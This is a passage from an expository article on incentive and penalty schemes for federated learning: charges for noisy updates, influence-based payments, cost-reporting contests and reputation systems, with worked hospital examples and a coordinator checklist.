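It is then an equilibrium for every client to be honest, and honest clients pay nothing on average. The result requires clients to value money and accuracy on the same scale, and to draw their data in the same way, so that none expects to be an outlier. For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough charges keep the added noise below any chosen level. The proof covers only random noise in amounts that clients fix beforehand, so it does not apply to a rival that pushes the model in a chosen direction.

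They tested the charges on tweets and on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, with a third of the clients adding noise. With a high enough C, clients did best by adding almost no noise. On the handwriting, heavy noise raised the model's error measure by 0.042. Even at a C several times higher than needed to deter that noise, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006. Combining updates by their median helped but couldn't replace the charges, because clients could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

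In a version without money, the coordinator sends noisier estimates to clients whose reports look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later corrected their result for this version, after an attempt to formalise it in Lean, a proof-checking language, using a language model exposed a missing assumption. A client that ignores the shared estimate isn't deterred by receiving a noisy one, so it can still spoil the estimate. The method therefore works only on rivals that want to use the model themselves.

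### Paying for measured improvement

*Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) describes a scheme that pays each client in proportion to its influence, meaning how much its contribution reduces the model's error on test data. These payments give clients a reason to collect good data, which fines for suspicious updates do not.

If the three hospitals whose model earns a licence fee of €90,000 contribute in the order A, B, C, the fee rises from nothing to €60,000, then €66,000, then €90,000. Each hospital receives the increase it brings, so A gets €60,000, B €6,000 and C €24,000. The payments add up to the fee, so the coordinator stays within its budget. An exact copy of earlier data earns nothing. But B earns a tenth as much as A for equally good data because it came second. Richardson and colleagues want early contributors to earn more,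 since that discourages clients from holding data back, but two hospitals that joined on the same day would probably find this unfair.

When the coordinator scores several clients at once, their payments may not add up to the value of their combined data. If A and B contribute together and the coordinator measures what each adds to the old model, each receives 60, although their data are worth only 66 together. If it measures what the new model would lose without each of them, each receives 6. An earlier paper, *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019), shows how to rescale such payments to match the total improvement.

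They prove that when trusted test data are available, a client does best either by collecting real data and reporting them truthfully or by dropping out, whatever the other clients do. A high enough rate keeps every client from dropping out, though that rate may be more than the model is worth. The proof assumes that clients don't want to harm the model, expect real data to improve it, and know nothing about the coordinator's model. The last assumption is doubtful in federated learning because the coordinator sends clients the model every round.

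If the clients also supply the test data, honesty is still an equilibrium, but a client may do better by lying if enough others lie. For linear regression, the share of truthful reports has to exceed

1/2 + (R_true − R_fake) / (2r)

R_true is the error that remains when the best model for real data predicts real data, R_fake is the equivalent error for invented data, and r is the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. Invented data can be less noisy than real data, so R_fake can be smaller than R_true. If R_true is 0.3, R_fake is 0.1 and r is 0.5, more than 70% of the reports have to be truthful.

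The experiments tested the calculations, not whether clients were honest. On five real datasets, including wine ratings and Parkinson's symptoms, a fast approximation of influence had an average relative error below 0.3%, compared with 1% to 16% for an older approximation.

### Penalties that depend on reported costs

A coordinator could also fine clients that use less data than they would have used alone. As with accuracy shaping, the coordinator would need to know clients' costs, which they could overstate.

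Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, add a contest to deal with this:

1. Each client reports its cost per record.
2. The coordinator works out how much data a client with that cost would use alone, and sets a penalty that makes this amount the client's best choice.
3. Each client pays a fee equal to what it gains from training with the others.
4. The coordinator puts clients into random groups of three. In each group, the client with the middle reported cost wins about three times the average fee.

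If thirty hospitals each gain €9,000 from cooperating, ten of them win about €26,000 each. Before legal and staff costs, the other twenty end up no better off than if they had trained alone. A client that believes its cost is typical is most likely to win if it reports that cost truthfully.

Bornstein and colleagues prove that each client does best by telling the truth and using as much data as it would alone, and that no client does worse than it would alone. They assume that clients have similar data, don't collude, and each think their own cost is equally likely to be above or below any other client's. Every client therefore expects to win half the time, although only a third of clients can win. A small hospital that knows 90% of the others have lower costs would win 18% of the time by telling the truth and 50% of the time by reporting the median cost. If it reported the median, it would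 have to supply more data or pay a penalty, which may deter it, but the proof doesn't cover a client with this knowledge.

In tests with 16 clients, FACT cut clients' combined loss from model error and data costs to as little as a third of the loss from training alone on photographs, and a quarter on digits. With ten simulated hospitals and images of skin lesions, the loss fell by 66%. In every test, clients did best when they reported their costs honestly. But Bornstein and colleagues drew the competing costs from a range centred on each client's own cost, and so assumed that every client is typical. This also lets each client win about half its contests, so the average gains are probably too high.

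FACT does nothing about false record counts or updates, because it assumes that the coordinator can see how much data each client uses. *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too* (Doshi, Kesari and colleagues, 2025) addresses both. After each round, every client reports how much the new model is worth to it. The coordinator pays each client the total that the others report, less an amount the client can't affect, so each client gains from whatever helps the whole group. The coordinator also fines a client whose reported value doesn't fit its reported data. The paper proves that no client gains by lying in a round when the others are honest. However, the payments need not add up to zero, so someone may have to put in money. The coordinator also has to know what the model should be worth to each client, which is difficult when that depends on private data.

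### Reputation and future rounds

A single suspicious update proves little, but a coordinator that works with the same clients for months can collect evidence. Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025), in *MURIM*, base a reputation on two checks in every round:

1. The coordinator predicts how long training should take with the computing power a client reports, and compares this with the actual time.
2. It scores each update by its size and how well its direction matches the combined update, then checks whether the score lies far outside the middle half of all clients' scores. This is meant to catch clients that add more privacy noise than the rules allow.
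3. Each check gives 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a borderline result and 0 for a failure. The coordinator multiplies the two, so a pass and a borderline result give 0.5.
4. It builds up the evidence over the rounds. Clients with a better record earn more, and the coordinator drops those that fall below a threshold.

Madabushi and colleagues ran most of their simulations with 100 clients, ten of whom lied, using digits, pictures of clothing and census records. When clients had similar data, the coordinator removed every liar and no honest client. The table shows the results for the census records when clients' data differed.

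| Threshold | Liars left (of 10) | Honest clients removed (of 90) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 | 56% |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 49% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 5.1 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 7.6 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 | 59% |

At the strictest threshold, half of the clients that the coordinator removed were honest. Accuracy showed no clear pattern across thresholds, so it would not have helped much in choosing one. Madabushi and colleagues could count the wrongly removed clients because they had created the liars themselves, but a real coordinator can't make that count.

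Madabushi and colleagues report that MURIM is up to 85% more robust to attacks. When clients sent reversed updates, MURIM lost 0.87 points of accuracy and federated averaging with added privacy noise lost 5.92, a difference that matches the 85% figure. Ordinary federated averaging lost only 1.29 points, so MURIM's loss was about a third smaller. The researchers do not prove that honesty is a client's best choice under MURIM, and they leave collusion to later work.

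A client has reason to protect its reputation only if it expects to need it later. Suppose a hospital saves €20,000 by faking this year's training, and each future year of honest membership is worth €10,000 more to it than being outside. The coordinator catches half of all fakes and expels those clients. If each year is followed by another with probability d, the hospital can expect d / (1 − d) more years. With d = 0.9, that is nine years worth €90,000, so faking saves €20,000 but loses €45,000 on average. With d = 0.75, it is three years worth €30,000, so the average loss is €15,000 and the hospital gains by faking.

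A fixed end date weakens this incentive. Nobody fears expulsion in the last year, so every client may stop training then. Membership in that year becomes worthless, which removes the threat from the year before as well. To counter this, the coordinator can hold back part of each client's reward until it has tested the final model. Even without an end date, equilibria in repeated federations can be inefficient, according to work by Mao and co-authors that Doshi and colleagues cite. None of this helps with phones that take part only once.

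### Checking updates and hiding them

Nearly all of these methods need information that secure aggregation hides. Chakarov and colleagues' rule uses the length of each update, Dorner and colleagues' rule uses its distance from the average, and influence payments require testing the model with and without each update. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* has a truthful rule that pays clients exactly what their samples cost, but according to Doshi and colleagues, this rule doesn't keep the data private.

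A sealed server like the one in Swift's trials seems the most practical compromise. The program inside can read each update, calculate the payments and release only the payments and the combined model. But the payments themselves reveal some information. Under Chakarov and colleagues' rule, they show whose updates are longest, which may reveal that a hospital has unusual patients. Richardson and colleagues have calculated influence privately for some regression models, but they describe the general problem as open.

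The coordinator could also use secure aggregation within small groups. For example, it could divide twenty hospitals into four groups of five and test each group's total. By changing the groups every round, it can find a hospital whose groups keep doing badly. This takes many rounds and hides each hospital among five instead of twenty.

Noise added for privacy causes a further problem because it looks the same as sabotage. A hospital that adds noise to protect its patients' privacy would pay the same fine as a rival that adds it to spoil the model. The coordinator should agree on an amount of noise with each client in advance and allow for it in the charges.

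### Honest clients with rare data

Hospital C, with its rare cases, is the client most likely to be penalized by mistake. Suppose again that A's and B's updates are (1, 0) and C's is (0, 1), and that all three count equally. The average is (0.67, 0.33). C's squared distance from it is 0.89, and A's and B's are 0.22 each. Under Dorner and colleagues' rule, C pays 0.67 times the penalty constant each round, and A and B each receive half of that. Under Chakarov and colleagues' rule, nobody pays, because all three updates have the same length.

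Discarding outliers can be worse for C than a fine. Doshi and colleagues tested a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. It kept the model's total value to clients close to normal when up to 20% of clients sent false updates. With only these three hospitals, though, it would leave (1, 0), and none of C's work would remain in the model.

Dorner and colleagues warn that clients who expect to be outliers may not join at all, and that honest clients could owe large payments through bad luck. They recommend keeping penalties low and using them only with firms. It would also help to cap each client's total payments and to measure influence on a test set that includes rare cases, where C's update should look valuable instead of suspicious.

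### Checks to run

Before training starts, the coordinator should:

1. Check a sample of each institution's records on site, or have an auditor do it, and avoid paying by record count.
2. Obtain test data from a trusted source, include rare cases, and keep the data secret.
3. Run a short pilot to learn how long each client's updates normally are and how long training takes.
4. Agree in the contract on privacy noise, a cap on penalties, a way to appeal, and how much of the reward to hold back until the end.

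During training, it should:

1. Look for updates that are zero, repeat the last combined update or closely match another client's.
2. Compare each client with its own history as well as with the other clients.
3. Test the model with and without a suspicious update, on common and rare cases separately.
4. Ask the client for an explanation, and have someone who knows the data review it, before withholding a reward or expelling anyone.
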